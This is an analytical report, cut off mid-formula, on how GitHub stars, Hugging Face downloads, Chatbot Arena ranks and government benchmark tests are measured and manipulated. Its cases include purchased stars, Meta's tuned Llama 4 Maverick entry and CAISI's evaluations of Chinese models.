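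The OECD's AI observatory counts commits. According to its method note, *GitHub data*, to assign contributions to countries it first reads the location each contributor entered in their profile. If that field is empty or unrecognisable, it tries the ending of the email address, such as ".fr", though ".com" doesn't indicate a country. For projects without stars or forks, it assumes the owner did all the work. In 2025 these steps placed only 33.1% of contributions in a country, down from 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2018.

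The observatory then divides the commits it couldn't place among countries in the same proportions as those it could. This is fair only if people in every country are equally willing to say where they live. Suppose Chinese and American developers each make 100 commits to a project, but the observatory can place only 20 of the Chinese ones and 40 of the American ones. China would get a third of the credit instead of half. The observatory also uses the most recent location it finds, so a researcher's move from Beijing to California can shift credit for years of earlier commits from China to the United States.

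Neither institution's figures cover Gitee or GitCode, Chinese sites that many developers use instead of GitHub. Stanford HAI thinks China's reported share is probably too low as a result. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tracks research software with a tool called ORCA. For judging a particular laboratory, following individual projects is likely to be more useful than a national total, which counts a list of links the same as a program that thousands of companies run.

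### What a star costs

Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, cite prices as low as $0.10 a star. Sellers usually deal in batches of 50 or 100, so getting an unnoticed project over Stanford's threshold costs about $5. China has about 22,800 projects above the threshold, or 11% of the total. Raising that share to 12% would take about 2,300 more, at a cost of under $12,000, and GitHub has millions of obscure AI projects to choose from. There is no sign that anyone has tried this, but at that price the indicator has little protection against it.

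The trade in GitHub stars was already well organised in 2019. For *Understanding Promotion-as-a-Service on GitHub* (2020), Du, Yang and colleagues joined chat groups where members sold stars for $0.40 and forks for $0.50. They also studied GitStar, a site whose members, mostly in China, starred one another's projects and could look up who had failed to do so in return. Job hunting drove some of the demand. Employers advertising on Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment site, commonly asked programmers for a repository with at least 100 stars, which would have cost $40. There were also sellers in North America and Europe, who took payment by PayPal or Bitcoin.

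Du and colleagues ordered stars and forks for a test repository, noted which accounts delivered them, and trained a classifier to find similar accounts. The classifier flagged 63,872 accounts active between 2015 and 2019. Many looked more convincing than ordinary users. About 78% of the suspected accounts from 2018 had a personal profile picture, compared with 26% of a random sample. GitHub had banned only 4.2% of those suspected accounts.

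### How StarScout looks for bought stars

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of fake stars, *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*. They built a tool, StarScout, and ran it on GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024, when users gave 326 million stars. StarScout is based on the idea that a seller must either create throwaway accounts or reuse accounts, and that both leave a pattern.

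StarScout looks for throwaway accounts, which starred one repository, did at most one other thing there on the same day, and never did anything else in public. Some belong to real people who signed up, starred a project and lost interest, so StarScout ignores these accounts unless at least 50 have starred the same repository. A famous release could attract thousands of such people.

Accounts that a seller uses repeatedly move in lockstep. StarScout searches for a group of at least 50 accounts and at least ten repositories in which every repository received stars from half the group or more within 30 days:

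stars from the group, per repository, within 30 days ≥ 0.5 × 50 = 25

Because only half the accounts have to appear each time, a seller can't avoid detection just by rotating them. The search uses an algorithm that Facebook had deployed against fake likes. It starts from one repository and looks for the largest group around it, which is fast enough to cover all of GitHub but may miss some groups.

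The two searches together found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories, which is the figure in the paper's title. That total includes stars on well-known projects whose owners had probably bought nothing, because sellers' accounts seem to star popular repositories to look normal. The researchers therefore kept a repository only if suspected fake stars made up more than 10% of its all-time total. It also had to have at least one month in which it received more than 50 suspected fake stars and they outnumbered its other new stars. That left 3.81 million suspected fake stars on 18,617 repositories, given by about 301,000 accounts.

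Suspected campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, StarScout flagged 3,499 repositories, one in six of those that received at least 50 stars that month. Stars from suspected campaigns made up only about 1.2% of all stars given over the five and a half years. Across all subjects, these campaigns involved fewer stars in total than the 5.3 million that China's AI projects appeared to gain in one year. Mistakes about where people live probably distort national totals more than fraud does.

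### How reliable the detections are

Hao He and colleagues tested StarScout on a known malware operation, the Stargazer Ghost Network, rather than buying stars, which would have funded the sellers. StarScout found 688 of the network's 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of its 15,672 accounts.

How many repositories were wrongly flagged is harder to determine, so He and colleagues checked indirectly by looking at what had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90% of the flagged repositories were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Among accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%.

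Those differences are large, but both checks depend heavily on malware. Most of the vanished repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and GitHub had good reason to remove these whether or not anyone had paid for their stars. A high deletion rate is therefore much weaker evidence about an AI company's repository that is still online. He and colleagues call the stars "suspected", warn that even 99% accuracy would leave about 180 repositories wrongly flagged, and avoid naming any flagged repository that is not obviously malicious.

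### AI projects among the apparent buyers

Of the flagged repositories, 1,783 were still online. He and colleagues read 580 of them and classed 131 as spam or attempts to spread malware. Of the other 449, 96 were about AI or language models, more than on any other subject. The 580 are not a representative sample, because they included every flagged repository that had reached GitHub's trending page or was linked to a published software package. Among the repositories chosen at random, AI projects still made up 22% of the non-malicious ones, though tutorials and demonstrations were more common.

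Many of the AI repositories accompanied academic papers or promoted start-ups' products. Start-ups have a motive to buy stars because some investors treat them as a sign that a product is viable. Few flagged repositories of any kind got much further exposure. Only 78 appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending page for five programming languages, but 25 of those were AI projects.

### Whether bought stars bring real ones

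He and colleagues also compared each repository's real stars in a given month with the real and fake stars it had received earlier. A 1% increase in real stars was followed by 0.36% more real stars the next month and 0.15% more the month after. A 1% increase in fake stars was followed by 0.07% and 0.03% more real stars in those two months, but about 0.04% fewer after that. This suggests that bought stars help a repository slightly for less than two months and then harm it.

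It is less certain that buying stars harms a project. He and colleagues suggest that visitors may lose interest when they find little activity in a project with many stars. But they also point out that an inexperienced, short-sighted owner might both buy stars and run a project that few people want, in which case the purchase would not have caused the decline.

Shen and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing the projects at random. They took 622 Python packages that had just joined PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and asked acquaintances to star 100 of them. For 25 of the 100, they also bought 50 stars each from accounts created about three weeks earlier. The typical package in this group gained 69 stars. Over the next five months, Shen and colleagues found no detectable effect on downloads, forks or outside proposals for changes. With only 25 packages in the group,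 the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one He and colleagues report. A much larger campaign might also work better.

Most of the bought stars later disappeared, and the median in that group fell from about 70 to 22. Until GitHub removes such stars, they count in any total that doesn't filter them out, so they can mislead an analyst who reads only the total, even if they persuade no developers.

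### Backdated commits

Du and colleagues found that promoters also sold false work histories. The researchers' test repository originally showed two contributions in 2016. After promoters added forged commits, it showed 190.

Users can forge commit dates because Git, the program that GitHub is built around, takes the date from the computer where the commit is made and lets the user set it. This has innocent uses, such as working offline and uploading the results later. Du and colleagues were concerned about job applicants who wanted to look hard-working, but a laboratory could use the same trick to appear to have developed a method before a rival published it, and a new company could make itself look several years old.

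Accurate commit dates can also mislead. If an engineer commits code to a private repository in March and the company makes the repository public in June, the commit still carries the March date, even though outsiders could not see it until June. Anyone measuring how much warning public code gave needs the date the code became public.

GitHub's own log of public activity is better evidence for that, because GitHub sets the times. GH Archive, the public record that both Du's and He's teams used, stores when GitHub registered each upload to a public repository. Earlier copies made by other people can also reveal a changed date. Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents, its date and the commits before it, so changing an old date also changes the identifier of every later commit, and the repository no longer matches the earlier copy. Press coverage can settle the simplest cases.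 Outsiders were discussing MODEL1 in January 2026, so DeepSeek could not have added the name in April and backdated it. Without those reports, the commit date would have been much weaker evidence of a three-month lead.

### Inflated downloads and likes on Hugging Face

The clearest documented case of deliberate inflation on Hugging Face is a fake copy of an OpenAI model that criminals used to spread password-stealing software. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, reports that the repository reached first place on the site's trending list in under 18 hours in May 2026, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. HiddenLayer considers the numbers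 almost certainly inflated, and Hugging Face removed the repository.

The downloads may have been easy to produce. In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues wrote a script that downloaded each of 4,823 Python packages 100 times. PyPI's official records included the extra downloads, and a filter meant to exclude known bots did not remove them. The typical package gained no further downloads as a result of its larger total. Hugging Face counts requests for a small file as downloads, so a similar script there would not have to fetch the model.

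HiddenLayer traced some of the same suspicious accounts to another user, who had uploaded six repositories containing nearly identical malware on 24 April. One was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and DeepSeek had released the real V4 the same day. Two others had Qwen3.6 in their names. An analyst counting derivatives by searching for model names could have included all three.

There is very little evidence that AI laboratories inflate the downloads or likes of their own models, and no such case seems to be publicly documented. The malware case shows only that a few hundred accounts can put an unknown repository at the top of the trending list, at least for some hours.

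### Measures that cost more to fake

Activity that takes other people's time is harder to buy than a star. A study by He and colleagues found that flagged repositories and accounts had few bug reports, comments or proposed changes. Nearly 78% of the accounts did almost nothing but give stars, and 84% of the repositories were active for fewer than ten days. Several months of technical discussion between a project's developers and outsiders would be much more expensive to fake.

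Forks are a weaker safeguard than they look. About 7% of the accounts gave stars and forks in similar numbers, probably because some sellers offer both. The OECD's observatory measures a project's impact by its forks, so that measure can also be bought. Raw commit counts are easy to inflate too, since an owner can split one change into many commits and give them any dates.

Dependent projects, meaning other software that needs a given package to run, are probably the most useful of the common measures. He and colleagues linked 229 flagged repositories to 738 published packages. Half of those packages had at least 380 stars, but 70% had no dependent packages. Someone could inflate the count by creating dummy packages that list the target as a requirement. But it would be much harder to persuade the maintainers of a project such as vLLM to rely on code they didn't need, because they would have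 to review it and fix whatever it broke. An analyst should therefore check who the dependents are as well as how many there are.

This kind of evidence is biased towards libraries over model releases, because other programs rarely list a repository of model code as a requirement. It also takes months to build up, whereas stars arrive within hours. An analyst who has only stars can still check when they arrived and how old the accounts that gave them are. Shen and colleagues' purchase would have stood out immediately, because dozens of stars came within a few days from accounts created in the same week.

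### Whether states or leading laboratories buy popularity

None of these studies identifies a government or a leading AI laboratory as a buyer. The nearest cases are large companies that offered rewards for stars. SK Telecom, a South Korean mobile operator, reportedly gave free drinks for them in 2019. In 2021 OceanBase, a Chinese database business linked to Alibaba, offered gifts for stars, and its chief technology officer apologised after an outcry. GitHub's rules forbid such rewards, and He and colleagues count stars obtained this way as fake.

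The lack of evidence against leading laboratories is only mildly reassuring, because StarScout is poorly suited to detecting fake stars on their repositories. Its filter drops any repository where suspected fake stars make up 10% or less of the total. A laboratory with 100,000 real stars could buy 11,000 more for as little as $1,100 and stay below that limit.

A project that already had 100,000 stars would have little reason to buy more, since an extra 11,000 would hardly change how anyone saw it and being caught would be embarrassing. An unknown start-up has more to gain, because a few thousand stars might get it a meeting with an investor. Analysts should probably be most suspicious of star counts when using them to spot new foreign developers, because they have the least other evidence about those developers.

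## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: how a leaderboard rank can be raised

In early April 2025 Meta released an open-weight model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called Arena. That score, which put Maverick in second place, came from a version tuned to please the people who vote on the leaderboard. The version that people could download was different, and by 12 April it stood 32nd. Meta is American, but Chinese developers enter the same leaderboard, and analysts often cite its ranks as evidence of how good Chinese models are.

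### How votes become a score

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn visitors' blind choices between two answers into a strength for each model. It publishes these strengths on a more convenient scale, where a model's score is 1,000 plus 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength. If R_A and R_B are the scores of two models, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

For a model that leads by 100 points, this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64, so it should win about 64 votes out of 100. Doubling a model's strength adds about 120 points to its score. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so a reader can't interpret a score of 1417 without knowing what the other models scored.

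Every score has a margin of error because it is based on a limited number of votes. For a model facing evenly matched opponents, the error has a standard deviation of about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Arena accounts for these margins when it assigns ranks, so models whose scores are too close to separate can share a place, as DeepSeek's R1 did in January 2025.

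### The model Meta entered

Meta's launch announcement, reproduced in Willison's *llama 4*, credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. Meta had therefore disclosed that the scored model differed from the released one, but readers could not tell by how much. Testers soon found that Maverick did much worse on other platforms than its Arena rank suggested, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

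Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. In these battles, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also promised to tighten its rules and added the version from Hugging Face to the leaderboard. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* reported that this version placed behind older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

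Style explains part of the difference. In Arena's "style control" ranking, which corrects for length and formatting, the experimental version was fifth instead of second, still far above 32nd. The tuning probably also changed things that the adjustment doesn't measure, such as tone.

Neither Arena rank, second or 32nd, was a good guide to what the released model could do. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the model 15th of the 101 tracked at the time on a capability index that combines many tests. The index and the Arena list contain different models, so 15th and 32nd aren't directly comparable, but the index suggests that Maverick was respectable and far from second. The Decoder also noted that the Arena list ranking Maverick 32nd put the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that the gaps between models were often marginal.

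Maverick's worst results came on long texts. In Fiction.live's story comprehension test, it scored 28.1% on texts of 120,000 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Arena could not have exposed this weakness, because it limited prompts to 12,000 characters.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, blamed the uneven results on services that were still adjusting their software to the new model. He also denied that Meta had trained on test questions. Software problems may have hurt Maverick elsewhere, but they don't explain the customised entry on Arena. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was openly critical of Meta by then, but his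 account matches what Arena had already published. It is also compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can enter a specially tuned model without training it on the test.

An analyst could have caught the problem on the first day by comparing the model names. Arena listed "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", while Hugging Face hosted "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct".

### Twenty-seven private versions

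The experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta tested. Soon after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 unreleased versions on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes on Arena. The study's data covered about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025.

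Arena leaves private models out of its public data, so the researchers had to find them on the site. Between January and March 2025 they ran a program that collected 5,864 battles, at about 150 a day. The program asked each model what it was and who had trained it, and voted only for ties to avoid disturbing the rankings. After Meta, Google had the most private versions with ten, followed by Amazon with seven.

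Asking a model for its name is a rough way to identify its maker. Hunter Alpha's answers did not name its maker, and some of Arena's own experimental entries, which passed questions on to other companies' models, gave their name as ChatGPT. But most of the Meta versions gave the name Meta or Llama repeatedly, some dozens of times, and Arena did not dispute the total in its reply.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed Singh and colleagues' charge that an unstated policy let a few preferred companies test many versions. LMArena (the organisation's name at the time) answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many models as LMArena had room for. But it also promised to state explicitly in future rules that everyone may test several versions, which suggests that the existing rules had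 not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories.

LMArena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested a model privately before that period and that it entered four versions to study the practice, which weakens the comparison as evidence of equal treatment.

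### What picking the best version is worth

Suppose a developer enters 27 versions that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ, because different people vote on each of them. If the scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly what 1,200 votes per version would produce, the highest of the 27 will on average be about two standard deviations too high:

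expected gain ≈ 2 × 10 = 20 points

A developer that releases only the top scorer therefore starts about 20 points ahead of a rival that entered a single model of the same quality. By the formula above, a 20-point lead means winning 53 votes in 100 instead of 50. Few users would notice that difference, but it can raise a model several places on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the organisers. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not meaningfully different. But noise alone had given the same model two different ranks, and a developer could have published the better one. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

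The two sides are closer on the size of this effect than their language suggests. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, an approximate formula in the paper gives a gain of 17.7 points. The formula overestimates the gain for numbers this small, and the exact calculation gives about 14. LMArena put the gain at about 11.

The paper and LMArena disagree much more about how far testing several versions raises the best score when the versions really differ. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in a simulation, but elsewhere gives about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily and that the simulation was unrelated to real Arena data. The objection is fair with regard to the size of the gain, which depends largely on the assumed spread. Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how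 much the 27 versions differed.

If the versions do differ, part of the gain comes from lucky votes and fades as new votes arrive. The rest lasts because it comes from choosing a version that voters prefer. With a true spread of 20 points and voting noise of 6, about nine-tenths of the winner's advantage would last. LMArena considers this a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the lasting part shows only that a version is the best at winning Arena votes. A laboratory that chooses its releases this way will gradually move towards whatever those voters like, which could produce habits like Maverick's use of emoticons.

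LMArena also said it had always published results only for publicly available models. This rule is meant to stop a developer from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, though it evidently failed with Maverick. It does not remove the effect of selection, because the scores of rejected versions stay hidden and readers can't tell whether the published one was the best of 27 or the only attempt. Until 2025, LMArena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, including those cast during private testing. A launch score could therefore rest entirely on the votes that had led the developer to choose that version.

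### Learning from Arena's prompts

Private testing also gives developers data. Each battle sends a user's prompt to two models, and a company that runs its own model for Arena can keep the prompts it receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and another 41 fully open-source models, whose licences allow almost any use, received 8.9%.

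LMArena accused the researchers of putting the share of open models at 8.8% when the official figure was 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about definitions. The lower figure leaves out models such as Llama and Google's Gemma, which anyone can download but whose licences impose conditions. The paper counts those models as a separate group, and including them raises the share to 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to find out how much the data help. The copies differed only in how much of their final training data came from Arena. The researchers then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

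| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copy trained on the most Arena data won more than twice as often as the copy trained on none, but showed no gain in knowledge. If human voters had agreed with the AI judge, the improvement would have equalled about 200 Arena points, far more than lucky selection could provide.

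The experiment's main weakness is that it uses ArenaHard as a substitute for Arena. LMArena focused on this in its response, pointing out that ArenaHard has no human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's rankings, but such a correlation can stop holding once a developer trains specifically for this kind of prompt. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to do better on Arena-style questions without becoming more knowledgeable, but not how many places a leading laboratory could gain that way.

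Old prompts are useful because users submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. If so many prompts return, Arena's open-ended format only partly protects it from contamination, the usual problem with fixed tests.

### Unequal exposure and quiet removals

Arena shows some models more often than others. Singh and colleagues recorded each developer's highest share of a single day's battles, which was 34% for Google and OpenAI but 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because each day's sample contained only 100 to 200 battles and a developer with many models has more chances of one unusually high reading. LMArena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often because users prefer them. Extra battles don't raise a score by themselves, but they make it more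 precise and bring in more prompts.

The paper also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The share that had almost stopped appearing was 80% for closed models and between 87% and 89% for the two kinds of open model. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

Removing models can distort the ranking because users' questions change over time. Bradley-Terry scoring treats a win last year and a win today as measuring the same thing. In one of the paper's simulations, four models competed while the mix of tasks shifted, and removing one halfway through changed the final order. For Chinese models, the language of the prompts matters. Chinese prompts made up 16.4% of the total in March 2024 and 6.2% in January 2025, so being unusually good in Chinese could help a model's score much more in the earlier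 month.

### Chinese developers on Arena

Singh and colleagues found little private testing by Chinese companies. The table shows their counts for January to March 2025 across the chat and image leaderboards, along with each developer's highest daily share of chat battles.

| Developer | Private versions identified | Public models seen | Highest daily share of battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 43 | 3 | 18% |
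| Google | 10 | 15 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 9 | 34% |
| Alibaba | 1 | 5 | 15% |
| StepFun | 1 | 1 | 6% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 3 | 13% |
| Tencent | 0 | 4 | 10% |
| Zhipu | 0 | 1 | 7% |

On these numbers, selecting among private versions raised Meta's and Google's ranks more than any Chinese developer's. Arena comparisons of the best Chinese and American models in early 2025 may therefore have slightly understated the Chinese models' relative capability. The sampling figures are not evidence that Arena treated Chinese companies worse as a group, since Alibaba and DeepSeek had higher peak sampling rates than several Western developers.

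The evidence is thin, though. The makers of another 14 private models were never identified, and a few of those models could have been Chinese. The data also cover only three months, a period that included Meta's preparations for a major launch. A Chinese laboratory between releases would have had nothing to test during that time.

The Chinese search company Baidu has publicly entered several versions of the same model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records six dated versions of ERNIE 5.0 between 7 November 2025 and 14 January 2026, four on the text leaderboard and two on the image leaderboard. Amazon did something similar with its Nova models. Because the scores of public versions remain visible, an analyst can count the attempts, but a company may still quote only its best score in a press release.

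Chinese models now tend to receive an Arena rank within days of launch. Zhipu's GLM-5 joined the text leaderboard on 11 February 2026, the day the company confirmed it was behind Pony Alpha. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro followed on 20 March, two days after Xiaomi said Hunter Alpha was its model. The changelog dates DeepSeek V4's listing to 23 April, when it was presumably already 24 April in China. A score that appears on launch day probably includes votes cast before the launch, which are the votes that selection can inflate.

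### Rigged votes

Outsiders can also try to raise a model's rank by casting dishonest votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (January 2025) simulated such attacks on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes rather than the live site. They found that a few hundred dishonest votes could improve a model's rank, but a rise of roughly ten places took about 20,000.

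Min and colleagues also tested three defences: suspending accounts that repeatedly cast the same vote, flagging voters with unusual voting patterns, and discarding votes that contradict the models' known records. Each defence weakened at least some attacks, but none stopped them all. They had warned Arena of the problem in September 2024.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that attackers could still exploit any open leaderboard of this type through their votes, their choice of prompts or the models they submit. Each method raised some models by up to 15 or 20 places, and a combination of methods raised some by up to 45. However, their simulations used about 100,000 old votes, and Arena has since collected more than 82 million, so the same number of false votes should now have much less effect on an established model. The rank of a new model with only a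 few thousand votes is easier to change. None of these studies reports that a developer has rigged its rank.

Small differences at the top of the leaderboard are unreliable even when everyone votes honestly. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), removing a few carefully chosen votes can change which models lead. An analyst should not read much into a Chinese model's move between third place and first if the scores are nearly level.

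### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has fixed the specific fault that the Maverick case exposed. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets a developer publish a score shortly before release only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The public must get access to the model within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released version.

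Developers can still select among private versions of a model, because Arena lets them test several anonymously at once, receive the results privately and withdraw any they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit how many versions a developer can test at a time, for example to three, but the 2026 policy does neither. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after its release. This addresses the part of the gain from selection that is due to chance, provided that readers notice the label and wait for the new votes.

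LMArena's vote requirement has become less strict, or at least less definite. Under its earlier rules, LMArena generally tested a public model until it had 3,000 votes, or fewer if its rank was already clear. In its 2026 policy, LMArena requires at least 1,000 votes and says the number is typically higher. The noise is about 11 points at 1,000 votes, compared with 6 at 3,000, so the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 22 points instead of 13. The policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough to remove the "preliminary" label.

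Other changes make the scores harder to distort:

- In July 2025 Arena strengthened its existing limit on how often the most common prompts count, which now removes about 10% of votes. It also tightened its filter for conversations in which a user tries to find out a model's name.
- In the same month it introduced an improved weighting scheme, so that models which appear more often don't dominate the calculation. The margins of error became wider and more models tied.
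- In September 2025 it started discarding votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.
- In May 2026 it corrected two biases in a new source of votes. Users had favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.

Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. It still shares conversations from private tests with the developers whose models were tested, so they keep their data advantage. Outsiders can rerun the ranking with open-source code, but Arena releases only part of its data, and auditing that part can't show how many versions a developer tried.

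### What voters reward

If every developer entered one model and every vote was honest, the ranking would measure which answers Arena's visitors prefer in conversation. Those visitors are disproportionately software developers, and their interests are uneven. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. For many everyday requests, preference is close to what matters, because the user is the best judge of whether a reply helped.

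On hard tasks, voters may not prefer the more capable model. Somebody who asks for a difficult proof or a diagnosis often can't tell whether the answer is right, and may choose the clearer or more confident one. Two models that answer easy questions equally well will also split the votes on those questions, even if one is much better on hard ones. Since most prompts are not very hard, the overall score can make a large difference in ability look small. Arena scores may therefore understate how far Chinese developers trail, because a model could almost match the leading ones on Arena while remaining well behind on research mathematics or long programming tasks.

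Arena has tried to address this by adding more specialised rankings. Its Expert leaderboard, launched in November 2025, uses only the 5.5% of prompts that require the most specific knowledge and reasoning, and according to Arena it separates models more sharply. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer jobs that involve tools, based on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the resulting file or ask for another attempt. A download still only suggests that the user was satisfied and doesn't guarantee that the file was correct.

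These newer rankings are probably more informative about capability than the text leaderboard, but less stable. On 30 September and 12 October 2026, Arena changed how it calculates two of Agent Arena's measures, and many unchanged models moved on the second measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, joined Agent Arena on 24 October. Its results are directly comparable with an older Kimi model's only if both scores use the new definitions.

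## DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: government tests against developers' own scores

A week after DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own test of the model. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Most of the difference seems to have come from the questions each chose.

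### Testing a foreign model without asking its developer

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to evaluate China's most advanced models and publish the results. CAISI says it must also assess how widely foreign AI is used, the state of international competition, and whether rivals' systems have security flaws or "malign foreign influence". It published its first evaluation that September, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, trailed the best American model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

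CAISI needs cooperation to test the closed models of American laboratories. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements under which developers let the government evaluate models before release. CAISI can test an open-weight model without such an agreement. To test GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It sent no questions to Zhipu's service or to any other company that hosts the model.

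The developer therefore never sees CAISI's questions, so CAISI can reuse them. Hunter Alpha's developer could have seen the questions put to that model. CAISI also knows that it is testing the model the public can download, which Arena did not know when it tested Llama 4 Maverick.

CAISI used the developers' recommended settings for both V4 and GLM-5.2, since running a model badly would make it look worse than it is. It ran GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit format because Zhipu appeared to serve that version to its own customers. It then checked that it could reproduce scores the developers had published. For V4 it repeated GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and for GLM-5.2 it added AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. These checks would probably have revealed a faulty installation.

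### DeepSeek V4 on public and held-out tests

CAISI tested V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, on nine benchmarks. The table compares its scores with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's figures had suggested that V4 was equal to Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in the evaluation.

| Benchmark | Task | Available to the public? | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
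|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real faults in well-known software | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve security puzzles | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract visual puzzles | No, though a few outsiders may have seen it | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer science questions | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
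| FrontierScience | Solve harder science problems | Yes | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Three mathematics contests (average) | Solve advanced high-school problems | Yes | 96% | 94% | 98% |

The results differ most between the two software engineering tests. V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. An analyst who saw only the SWE-Bench Verified result would have concluded that DeepSeek had almost caught up in programming.

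But V4 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience, and only one point lower on GPQA-Diamond. On these five tests alone, DeepSeek's claim of a two-month gap would have looked about right. The eight-month estimate depends heavily on the other four tests, especially PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the security puzzles.

### From scores to a lag in months

CAISI combines the benchmarks with a method from educational testing called item response theory. An examiner who gives different papers to different students can't simply compare their marks, because some papers are harder. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the whole record of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. In the version it uses, the chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

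p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

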